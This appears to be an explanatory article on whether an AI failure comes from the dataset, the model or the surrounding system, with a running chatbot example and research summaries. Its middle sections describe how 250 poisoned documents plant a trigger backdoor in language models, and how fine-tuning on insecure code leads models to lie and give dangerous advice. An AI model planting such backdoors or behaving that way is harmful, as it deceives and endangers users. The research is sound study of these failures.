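# Dataset, model and system levels of AI vulnerability: where a failure is located and why it matters

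## What are the dataset, model and system levels of an AI failure?

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build one, people collect data, run a training procedure that turns the data into a model, and then add other software so that people can use the model. A problem at any of these stages can cause the finished product to fail. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source catalogue of AI failures, sorts these problems into three levels: dataset, model and system.

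A failure here means an output or action that breaks a stated or implied requirement, whether or not anyone attacked the system. At the dataset level, the fault lies in the examples, labels or documents the model learns from. At the model level, the fault lies in the trained model itself, including the effects of its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm. At the system level, the fault lies in what surrounds the model in use, such as its instructions, the documents it receives, its tools and permissions, the software that runs it and the people who supervise it.

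Placing a failure at one of these levels is a claim about what caused it, and that claim can be wrong. Two such claims can also both be right, since a bad document and a poorly designed search tool may both contribute to a single bad answer. Getting the level right matters because it affects who has to change what, whether a public registry will accept the case, and who is legally responsible.

### From data to a working chatbot

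Suppose an online kitchenware shop wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. As is common, it starts from a language model that another company has already trained on a very large body of text, called the training data. During training, a procedure repeatedly hides a word, has the model assign a probability to each word that might fill the gap, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct word would get a higher probability next time. These numbers, called weights, make up the trained model, and anyone with access to them can copy them as a file.

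BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, is small enough by current standards to make the quantities easy to grasp. According to Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)*, the page describing one version on a site where developers share models, the training data were 11,038 unpublished books and the English Wikipedia. Training hid 15% of the words in each passage and ran for a million steps, with 256 passages per step. The resulting model has about 110 million weights.

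The shop's engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They use four thousand old customer conversations and the shop's policy documents. This changes the weights again, and the model now writes like the shop's staff and reproduces some of the shop's rules.

The customer uses more than the weights, though. An engineer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before anything the customer types. A retrieval component searches the shop's help pages for the one that best matches the question and pastes it into the model's input. Another tool looks up orders. Serving software passes text back and forth, and a staff member reads a sample of the conversations once a week.

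### One wrong answer with three possible causes

A shop gives customers thirty days from delivery to return goods, or fourteen if the goods were on clearance. A customer who paid full price for a kettle asks how long she has to return it, and the shop's chatbot says fourteen days. Here are three ways this could happen.

The fine-tuning data may have included an old policy document that gave everyone fourteen days, because nobody removed it when the shop changed the rule. If this version of the chatbot has no retrieval component, the model answers with the outdated rule it learned in fine-tuning, and the fault is at the dataset level. By the time the customer asks her question, the wrong rule is also in the weights, so deleting the document won't change the answer until the engineers retrain the model.

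A failure can also occur when the fine-tuning data are fine and the retrieval component works. The model receives the correct page, with both the thirty-day rule and the clearance exception, and an order record that lists the kettle at full price. It applies the exception anyway. Since the fine-tuning data and the retrieved information were sound, the natural place to look for the fault is the model.

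The fault could instead be at the system level. In that case, the data are clean and the model handles the correct page well, but the retrieval component ranks the page for trade customers, who get fourteen days, above the page for the public. The model then accurately restates the wrong page.

The customer sees the same sentence in all three cases, so a transcript of the chat can't distinguish them. A log of everything that went into the model would help more, because it would contain the trade customers' page. For the chatbot without retrieval, though, the log would contain a question but no page, which is consistent with both an outdated training document and a model that made up a number. To tell those two apart, somebody has to search the fine-tuning data or retrain the model without the suspect document.

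All of these checks apply the but-for test, which means considering whether the failure would have occurred if one component had been different and the rest unchanged. Replacing the old policy document and retraining, using a better model on the same input, or pasting in the right help page would each change the answer to thirty days in the matching case. The test gives less clear results when any of several changes would have prevented the error. For the shop with the outdated document, for example, adding a retrieval component might also have prevented it.

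The same outdated policy can cause a dataset fault or a system fault, depending on how it reaches the answer, although people would call both "bad data" in everyday speech. Suppose the policy had never been in the fine-tuning data but was still on the shop's help site, and the retrieval component fetched it when the customer asked. In the three-level scheme, this is a system fault, because the model never learned from the document and the shop can fix the problem by taking down a web page.

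The same example shows the difference between a repair and a mitigation. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) give the usual security definitions: a fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system, while a mitigation reduces the impact but leaves the code in place. In machine learning, a repair removes whatever condition is at fault. Here, that means removing the outdated document and fine-tuning again. If the shop instead added a line to the system prompt stating that the return period is thirty days, that would be a mitigation, perhaps quite a good one, but the old rule would still be in the weights and could resurface when a customer words the question oddly. Switching the chatbot off for good would also count as a fix under their definition.

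### How AVID records a failure

AVID's *Base Classes* documentation, which defines its entries, allows a vulnerability to pertain to one or more of the three levels. A vulnerability entry describes a recurring way of failing, while a separate report describes one occurrence of it, with evidence.

AVID grades reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An Issue is based on one or a few samples and an Advisory on several incidents, both judged qualitatively. A Measurement uses data and a metric. A Detection is a Measurement that has crossed some threshold or failed a statistical test. In the shop's case, a customer's screenshot would make an Issue and a folder of similar complaints an Advisory. If an engineer put five hundred refund questions to the chatbot and counted the errors, the count would be a Measurement, and it would become a Detection if the error rate passed a critical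 threshold. All of these reports could sit under one vulnerability entry about misstated refund periods. However, Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1* announced the first release with 13 vulnerabilities and only 5 reports.

The first entry in the database concerns BERT. AVID (2022) published it on 23 December of that year under the title "Gender Bias in Sentence Completion Tasks performed by bert-base-uncased", the last part being the technical name of the version described above. Two reports support it, and AVID's *Database* classes both as Detections. One uses HONEST, a score for how often a model completes a sentence about a person with something hurtful. The other uses WinoBias, a set of sentences that pair occupations with gendered pronouns. (In its explanation of the two layers, AVID gives the second report's number as R0002. In the database R0002 is the HONEST test of a different model,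 and the WinoBias report on BERT is R0003.)

The behaviour is easy to reproduce. Hugging Face's page for BERT lists the model's top five completions for "The man worked as a ..." as carpenter, waiter, barber, mechanic and salesman. For "The woman worked as a ..." they are nurse, waitress, maid, prostitute and cook, and BERT gives nurse a probability of about 22%.

AVID lists one affected artifact for this entry, of type "Model". That label identifies the thing tested in the two reports. It doesn't establish that the bias came from BERT's architecture or training rather than from the books and encyclopedia articles it was trained on.

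Other evidence on the cause is mixed. Hugging Face warns on the same page that BERT can make biased predictions even if its training data could be described as "fairly neutral", and *Bias and limitations*, a chapter of Hugging Face's course on language models, calls the data "apparently neutral". Both remarks suggest that the bias comes from the model. But neither source counts how often those books and articles portray nurses as women, so the neutrality is only an impression, and it is doubtful given that the data includes eleven thousand books.

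By contrast, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models (2025)* describes an experiment that continued BERT's original kind of training on a gender-balanced dataset. The dataset was made by counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. On the paper's measure, BERT-base's bias fell from 1.27 to 0.08 between "he" and "she", and from 2.51 to 0.36 between "his" and "her". So a change of data can remove most of the measured bias without a change of architecture. But this isn't a but-for test of the original data, because balanced text added later might correct a tendency that came from somewhere else, much as the shop's extra line in the system prompt can correct a rule that the model learned from an old document. The direct test would be to train BERT from scratch on balanced books and articles and then measure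 its bias again.

The result is in slight tension with the course chapter, where Hugging Face tells readers that fine-tuning on their own data won't make the bias disappear, but both can be true. The 2025 experiment used data built specifically to balance pronouns. A company that fine-tunes BERT on its own invoices or support tickets has no reason to expect the same effect.

### Harm, stage and attacker

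Three other questions about a failure are easy to confuse with the question of its level. AVID keeps two of them in separate fields.

The kind of harm is separate from the level of the failure. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* divides harms into Security, Ethics and Performance, and uses these categories whether the artifact under evaluation is a dataset, a model or a whole system. The wrong refund period is a performance problem. If the old policy document had told staff to refuse refunds to customers with foreign surnames, the harm would be ethical, but the fault would still be in the dataset. AVID files the BERT entry under Ethics, in the subcategory Group Fairness.

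A fault's level is distinct from the stage of development at which it entered. AVID uses six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. Level and stage often go together, as when the outdated policy document slipped in while the engineers were preparing data. But dataset faults can also enter after launch, as the bad examples did with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from some of its conversations with the public. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites Tay as a case in which tainted past conversations spoiled later ones.

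The BERT entry has the stage tag "Evaluation". Evaluating a model doesn't change its weights, so the bias can't have entered at that stage. The tag presumably marks when somebody measured the bias, so this field may not show when a fault entered.

Failures also differ in whether someone intended them. Siva Kumar and colleagues sort failures on this basis, listing eleven kinds that an active adversary causes and six that occur without one. The first group includes poisoning attacks, in which someone deliberately contaminates the data a model learns from. They describe an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant, in which researchers used malicious samples at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A clerical mistake in the same records could in principle do similar damage, also at the dataset level.

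For the kitchenware shop, an old policy that an employee forgot and a false policy that a competitor planted would produce the same fourteen-day answer and call for the same retraining. If a competitor planted the policy, the shop should also, for example, look for other planted documents and find out how the competitor got them in. A competitor could be responsible even if nobody broke in. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* lists eleven kinds of attack, seven of which involve no violation of access in the traditional sense. In those seven, the attacker only has to send the system inputs that any user could send.

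### Two meanings of "vulnerability"

Security specialists define "vulnerability" more narrowly than AVID does. Spring and colleagues use the definition from the CERT Coordination Center, a security-response group at Carnegie Mellon University, which says a vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) attributes an even narrower definition to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which assigns identifiers to publicly known security vulnerabilities. Under that definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit and that, when exploited, damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

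AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* adds unintentional failures to those security weaknesses: demographic bias in a dataset or model, incomplete or poor-quality data, and a model's oversensitivity to small changes in its input.

BERT's gender bias is a vulnerability in AVID's usage but most likely not in CVE's, because nobody has to exploit anything to get "nurse" out of the model and no intruder has tampered with it. Cattell and colleagues noticed the same problem with many prominent reports of bias and proposed the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Because the terminology is still unsettled, AVID paused new vulnerability entries when it rebuilt its database in 2026 and accepted new submissions only as reports.

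The kitchenware shop's wrong refund period would count as a vulnerability under AVID's broad usage. A security team using the CERT definition would call it a failure. The team would call the condition behind it a vulnerability only if someone could use it to get around a security policy, for instance by getting the chatbot to approve refunds the shop had not authorised.

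## How can a failure be traced to the training data?

The most direct way to test whether certain training examples caused a failure is to retrain the model without them and see whether the failure goes away. This is easy for the kitchenware shop, whose engineers can fine-tune again without the old returns policy and ask both versions the same refund questions.

Training involves chance, though, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical files can produce chatbots that answer some questions differently. A careful engineer would train several versions with the old policy and several without it, and compare the averages. But the customer complained about one particular chatbot, and *Prototype Language Models* (2026) points out that an average over random runs doesn't necessarily explain one particular trained model. Suppose nine out of ten versions trained with the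 old policy gave the right answer anyway. The document would have a small average effect, but it could still be why the tenth version got the answer wrong.

Fine-tuning on four thousand conversations takes little compute, but each test that retrains a large model from scratch takes about as much as the original training did. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this check computationally prohibitive for large models. Even for a small model like BERT, testing each of the 11,038 books in its training data separately would take 11,038 training runs, not counting Wikipedia.

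Those runs could also miss the cause. If the shop's files contain two copies of the old policy, removing only one leaves the other to cause the same failure, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the copy they removed played no part. They have to remove both at once, so they have to suspect both. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) raises the same problem for methods that score examples one at a time and add up the scores, because the sums ignore interactions between examples.

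### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use only the existing model to estimate what retraining would do. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

Write θ for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, a number that is large when the model predicts z badly. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible. At that minimum the average loss has no slope:

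(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0

Here ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Now give one example, z, a little extra importance ε. The minimum shifts to new weights θ_ε, where

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. If changing a weight would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, the curvature is high and the inverse is small, so the weight hardly moves.

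In the original average z counts for 1/n, so removing it amounts to setting ε to −1/n. The weights then move by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). To see what this does to a test case, multiply by the gradient of the test loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. To investigate the refund error, the engineers would use "fourteen days" as the test case. A positive result for a document would mean that removing it raises the loss on "fourteen days", that is, makes the wrong answer less likely.

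For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ estimates a number from three observations, 1, 2 and 9. With the loss ½(θ − z)² for each observation z, the best estimate is the mean, 4. The gradient for the observation 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and H is 1 because the second derivative of this loss is 1 everywhere. The formula estimates that removing 9 changes θ by (1/3) × 1 × (−5), or −1.67, from 4 to 2.33. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

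The formula gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size, because it divides by three, the original number of observations, when only two are left. For a mean, the estimate always falls short by 1/n of the true change, which is a third here and would be one part in four thousand for a single example removed from four thousand.

The estimate for the test loss has a further error because the formula treats the loss as a straight line, when it is actually a curve. Suppose the test value is 2. At θ = 4, the loss is 2 and its gradient is 2, so the formula predicts a change of 2 × (−1.67) = −3.33. This would bring the loss to −1.33, but a squared loss cannot be negative. The true loss after retraining is 0.125.

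Large models also make H impractical to write out. For BERT, with about 110 million weights, it would have some 12 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product H⁻¹ ∇L(test) once per test case and multiply it by each training example's gradient. A harder problem is that the derivation assumes the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, and neural networks generally satisfy neither condition.

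Koh and Liang checked the estimates against retraining on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple model that meets the assumptions, predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also tested a small neural network, removing each of the 100 most influential images in turn, and concluded that the estimates remain useful when the assumptions fail. However, after each removal they trained the network for another 30,000 steps from its existing weights, which the removed image had already influenced. This is a less demanding test than retraining from scratch.

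### How well the estimates work in language models

Yu and colleagues avoided the computation needed for retraining by testing attribution methods on invented facts. They fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights on documents they had written about these facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so only those documents could explain a correct answer. Then they counted how many of the documents each method ranked at the top.

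TRAK, a method descended from influence functions, found about 90% of the documents containing the invented facts when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had fifty differently worded ones. The share found by EK-FAC, which uses another approximation of H, fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK found almost nothing when the data also included documents that looked like the test question but dealt with something else. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines, did well throughout because the facts contained distinctive words.

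Part of this failure comes from the loss. The standard loss for language models is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. Its gradient contains the factor (1 − p). When p is 99%, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth, so the words the model has learned best appear to have almost no influence. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without the factor, and in one example the right document rose from rank 582 out of 1,000 to first. This change, together with counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

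Low scores for repeated facts can be accurate, though. When fifty documents state the same fact, removing one would probably change very little, so an accurate estimate of its effect should be small. Finding every document that supports an answer is a different task from predicting the effect of removing one, and a method may do well at only one of these tasks.

A few results do involve retraining. Yu and colleagues report that their new loss improved retraining results on an existing benchmark for all three methods they tried, by up to 4.9 times. *DATE-LM* (2025), another benchmark, plants false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. One experiment removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the model. The new model repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler baselines had.

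These comparisons show that some methods are better than others at finding suspect training examples, but not that the predicted effect sizes are right. Four billion weights is also small for a language model by 2026. An engineer can reasonably use attribution scores to list suspect examples, then retrain without them where that is affordable. For the kitchenware shop, searching the files for "fourteen" might work just as well.

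### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers can also run the retraining test in the other direction, by adding their own examples to clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusual scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each set-up three times with different random seeds.

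Each poisoned document opened with up to a thousand characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the trigger appeared in its input and then produce gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, a score for how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

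The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the rise then exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but it needed no more poisoned documents. For that model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Someone who inspects a random sample of such a dataset will almost certainly miss the cause, and will be wrong to think that so small a share can't matter. Retraining without one document at a time wouldn't reveal the cause either, since the other 249 would very likely still be enough to produce the failure. Even removing half can fail. If a model was trained with 500 poisoned documents, removing 250 would leave another 250, a number that worked at every size in the study. Testing each half this way would wrongly suggest that neither contributed to the failure.

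The study covers a narrow set of behaviours. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because they could measure it without further fine-tuning, but a model that writes nonsense is less dangerous than one that leaks a customer's address. In smaller experiments they got similar results with a backdoor that switches from English to German, and with one, added during fine-tuning, that makes a model comply with harmful requests. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. They did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they tested no model with more than 13 billion weights.

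### Insecure code, with and without a reason

A poisoned document looks strange to anyone who opens it, but ordinary-looking training data can also cause a failure that has little to do with its subject. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding conversations in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

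They also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it showed no such broad misbehaviour. The other kept the same insecure answers but changed the users' messages so that each user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on it didn't misbehave broadly on the standard test questions either.

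The teaching control is close to an ideal but-for test, because the answers stay the same, the stated reason for them changes, and the failure goes away. So insecure code wasn't enough to cause the broad misbehaviour on those questions. Someone who checked only the assistant's answers would have judged the two datasets identical.

In the influence formula, the gradient ∇L(z) depends on the whole example, including the request. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, computed these gradients for both datasets in an open model with 32 billion weights. Examples from the same dataset tended to push the weights in similar directions, while examples from different datasets often pushed at right angles or in opposite directions. He subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, which can make two groups look more opposed than they are. The result still supports the view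 that the same answer produces a different update when the request changes, but it's weak evidence that the updates cancel each other out. Giordani says this analysis alone doesn't prove causation.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer an explanation of why the request matters. If the request already accounts for the insecure code, the model is more likely to produce that code even before training, so training changes its general behaviour less. They tested this by adding one line to every insecure-code example: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When they later left the line out, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without it, as the explanation predicts, although they still wrote insecure code.

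The teaching dataset, used as a control, can also produce some misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on this dataset and reworded the standard questions to resemble the training examples, mentioning the preparation of class materials and legitimate purposes. Misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was fine-tuned on the teaching dataset, the rate was only 0.3%.

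The result of any retraining test therefore depends on which questions the tester asks. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but 25% were when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. An engineer who retrained the model without the insecure code and compared the two versions on ordinary questions would see almost no difference, and would wrongly conclude that the insecure code had not caused the problem.

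### A preference passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data contain nothing objectionable, unlike the insecure code. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tune another model, the student, on what remains, without telling it anything about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

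The effect can be large, but it depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named the cat 87% of the time when trained with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. When training could change all the weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time.

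Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at medium-sized corrections and disappeared when training changed all the weights, so they called the effect an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for each size of correction. The peak vanished, and smaller corrections transferred more. Training that changed all the weights also passed on the preference when it used far more number sequences. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues' evidence that it is fragile is still useful. In one of their tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

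Cloud and colleagues reported that the trait passes through numbers only if teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained weights. Their theoretical explanation depends on that shared start, and a simplified version is short. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that made it love cats. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how the outputs respond to each weight. Training the student to match the teacher, with a squared loss, moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJδ. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

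δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

A square is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, even if it is just a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its own table would replace one of the two Js, and the result could be negative.

The calculation explains why related models should be especially susceptible, but it doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated ones, which newer experiments suggest also happens. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared pairs of small models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, their size or their architecture, and found some transfer in every condition. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students in one family preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, by a typical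 margin of 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% did, and the typical margin was 0.8 points, though one student gained 61.

Transfer is therefore usually much stronger between related models but not exclusive to them, at least for lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to the way models represent a trait internally, which is partly specific to each model. When the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models. But those probabilities include ones for animal names, and removing them sharply reduced the effect, so less of the signal was hidden.

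Tang and colleagues also tested whether number frequencies alone could pass on the preference. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In one family of small models, the random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, and in another, 5% to 36%. If the signal lies partly in how often certain numbers occur across thousands of lists, no single list is responsible for it, and attribution methods that rank individual examples are poorly suited to tracing it.

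### Can a dataset be faulty in itself?

Data can be faulty before any model is trained on them if "faulty" means that they break some standard, but not if it means that they cause a failure. A shop's old returns policy became wrong when the rule changed, whether or not anyone trains a model on it, and a reader can discover this by comparing it with the current policy. Code with a security hole is also insecure before any model learns from it.

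Whether training data cause a failure also depends on the model. The same lists of numbers can give one student model a strong preference for cats and leave another almost unchanged. The same teaching examples produced noticeable misalignment in GPT-4.1 and very little in GPT-4o. Even a correctly labelled example can do harm, and checking its label would give no reason to remove it. Koh and Liang show an image of a handwritten 7 that made their model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two as very different.

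The poisoning study is the best case for the opposite view. Its 250 documents had much the same effect on models of four sizes, so one could fairly call them a fault in the data without naming a particular model. But the claim still has to specify a type of model and a number of documents, because the models all had the same general design and 100 such documents had no noticeable effect.

The cat-loving teacher's lists are skewed toward certain numbers, but the only reason to object to the skew is its effect on a student, since nobody has a standard for how often 437 should appear in a list of arbitrary numbers. A company could instead adopt a rule about where its data come from, for example that no training text may come from a model with an unwanted trait. It could then establish from its records, without training a student, that the lists break the rule, even if it read every list and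 found nothing wrong.

For the same reason, a dataset that causes no failure in one model may still cause one in another. Suppose the kitchenware shop fine-tunes a different language model on its uncorrected files, and the new chatbot gives the right refund period every time. The old policy in the files is still wrong, but it hasn't caused a failure in that chatbot. If the shop changes models again, its engineers will have to repeat the test.

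## When is the model at fault although its data were sound?

In June 2020 someone on Twitter posted a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama next to the sharp picture that PULSE, a research tool from Duke University, had made from it. The sharp picture showed a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's AI chief, responded to criticism of the result by writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He added in the same tweet that PULSE had learned from mainly white faces, and that the exact same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African (quoted in Synced, 2020).

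Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was sick of this framing. "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," she added in a tweet that The Gradient, an online AI magazine, reprinted. Several other researchers agreed with her. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the choice of loss function would matter even if the training data covered the whole American population. He wrote that almost everyone would come out white with squared error, while more people might come out black with absolute error.

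A small calculation supports his general point, though not his example. Let 0 stand for light skin and 1 for dark, and suppose that eight people in ten have light skin. If a model must give one answer for everybody, squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.2, and absolute error is smallest at the median, 0. So the answer that minimizes absolute error leaves out the minority here. The data are the same in both cases but the answers differ, so data alone can't determine what a model produces.

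LeCun then narrowed his claim, listing five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He still thought data was the main cause in modern systems, because networks now learn their own features from raw input, and that it was clearly the cause in PULSE.

PULSE searches the faces that an image generator called StyleGAN can produce for one that matches the blurry picture when shrunk. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the picture alone doesn't determine which face comes out. PULSE's creators blamed racially imbalanced training data. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a newsletter article on the controversy, they retrained the system on a more diverse dataset, and its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%. The artist Mario Klingemann kept the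 same StyleGAN model and changed only the search, starting it from different random points. He got more non-white faces from the same pixelated picture of Obama, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Changing the data and changing the search both affect the output, so LeCun could be right about PULSE's data and the search could still be partly at fault. But the search is software around the trained generator, so the three-level scheme counts it as part of the system, and Klingemann's faces are not evidence of a fault in the model. Finding such a fault requires keeping the data fixed and changing how the model is built or trained.

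### The argument that design choices distribute error

In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that models are often at fault even when their data are sound. She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. In her view, developers' design choices also affect which groups get more of the errors.

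FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, highlights two of her examples in its summary: how long developers train a model, and whether they use differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. This protects individuals, but it plausibly also limits what the model can learn about a group with only a few records. A larger group loses less, because thousands of records together can still affect the model.

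*Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) also objects to the usual remedy of rebalancing the data. Developers can only rebalance if they know in advance which sensitive features cause the bias and have labels for those features and all their proxies. A firm that doesn't record its customers' ages, for example, can't rebalance its data by age. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later article on AI ethics, says that developers rarely meet these conditions in practice.

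This second argument is weak evidence about the cause, though, because a problem can come from the data even if fixing the data is expensive. The experiments that Hooker and colleagues had published a year earlier are better evidence.

### Smaller networks trained on the same faces

Companies often compress a neural network so that it will run on a phone. One method, pruning, sets many of the network's weights to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the resulting errors fall evenly on different groups. They trained networks to decide whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were blond. The photographs stayed the same throughout. The researchers pruned between 30% and 99% of the weights during training, and trained 30 networks at each level to separate the effect of pruning from chance.

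Pruning 95% of the weights of a network that identifies blond people in CelebA photos lowered its overall accuracy only slightly, from 94.73% to 93.39%. False positives (people wrongly called blond) and false negatives (blond people the network missed) changed more. CelebA labels people only as male or not male.

| Error rate | No pruning | 95% pruned | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
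| False positives, others | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6% |
| False negatives, men | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8% |
| False negatives, others | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positives and conclude that compression consistently amplifies the unequal treatment of underrepresented groups. This is too strong for the comparison between men and others, because false negatives rose more among the others and the total error rate rose by about a quarter in both groups. The results for age support the conclusion more clearly, since total errors rose by 36% among older people and 21% among younger ones. Among older men, the false positive rate doubled, from 1.12% to 2.25%.

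*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a follow-up on networks with 80% to 99.5% of their weights removed, also found that the definition of bias matters. For instance, if bias means a gap in accuracy between groups, a developer may be able to reduce it only by making the network worse for the better-served group.

Pruning can also change which photographs are misclassified without lowering average accuracy. With half the weights removed, accuracy rose very slightly, to 94.81%, but the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from that among the unpruned ones on 638 photographs. A company that checked only average accuracy would have thought the compression harmless.

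These experiments pass the but-for test for a model-level fault, because the data were identical and the extra errors would not have occurred without pruning. The data may still have contributed. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set, against 14% for other blond people, and even the unpruned network missed 63% of blond men. The obvious explanation is a shortage of examples, which may also explain why pruning did more damage in some groups than in others. Hooker and colleagues could have tested this by repeating the experiment with a balanced set of photographs, but they didn't.

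### Fifty networks with the same test score

Two networks built with the same design choices can also differ, because training involves chance. Developers normally judge a model on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind as the training data, set aside for testing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on the data they are given in use.

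The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large set of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, they performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The ordinary scores were almost no help in predicting which copies would do better on the pixelated photographs.

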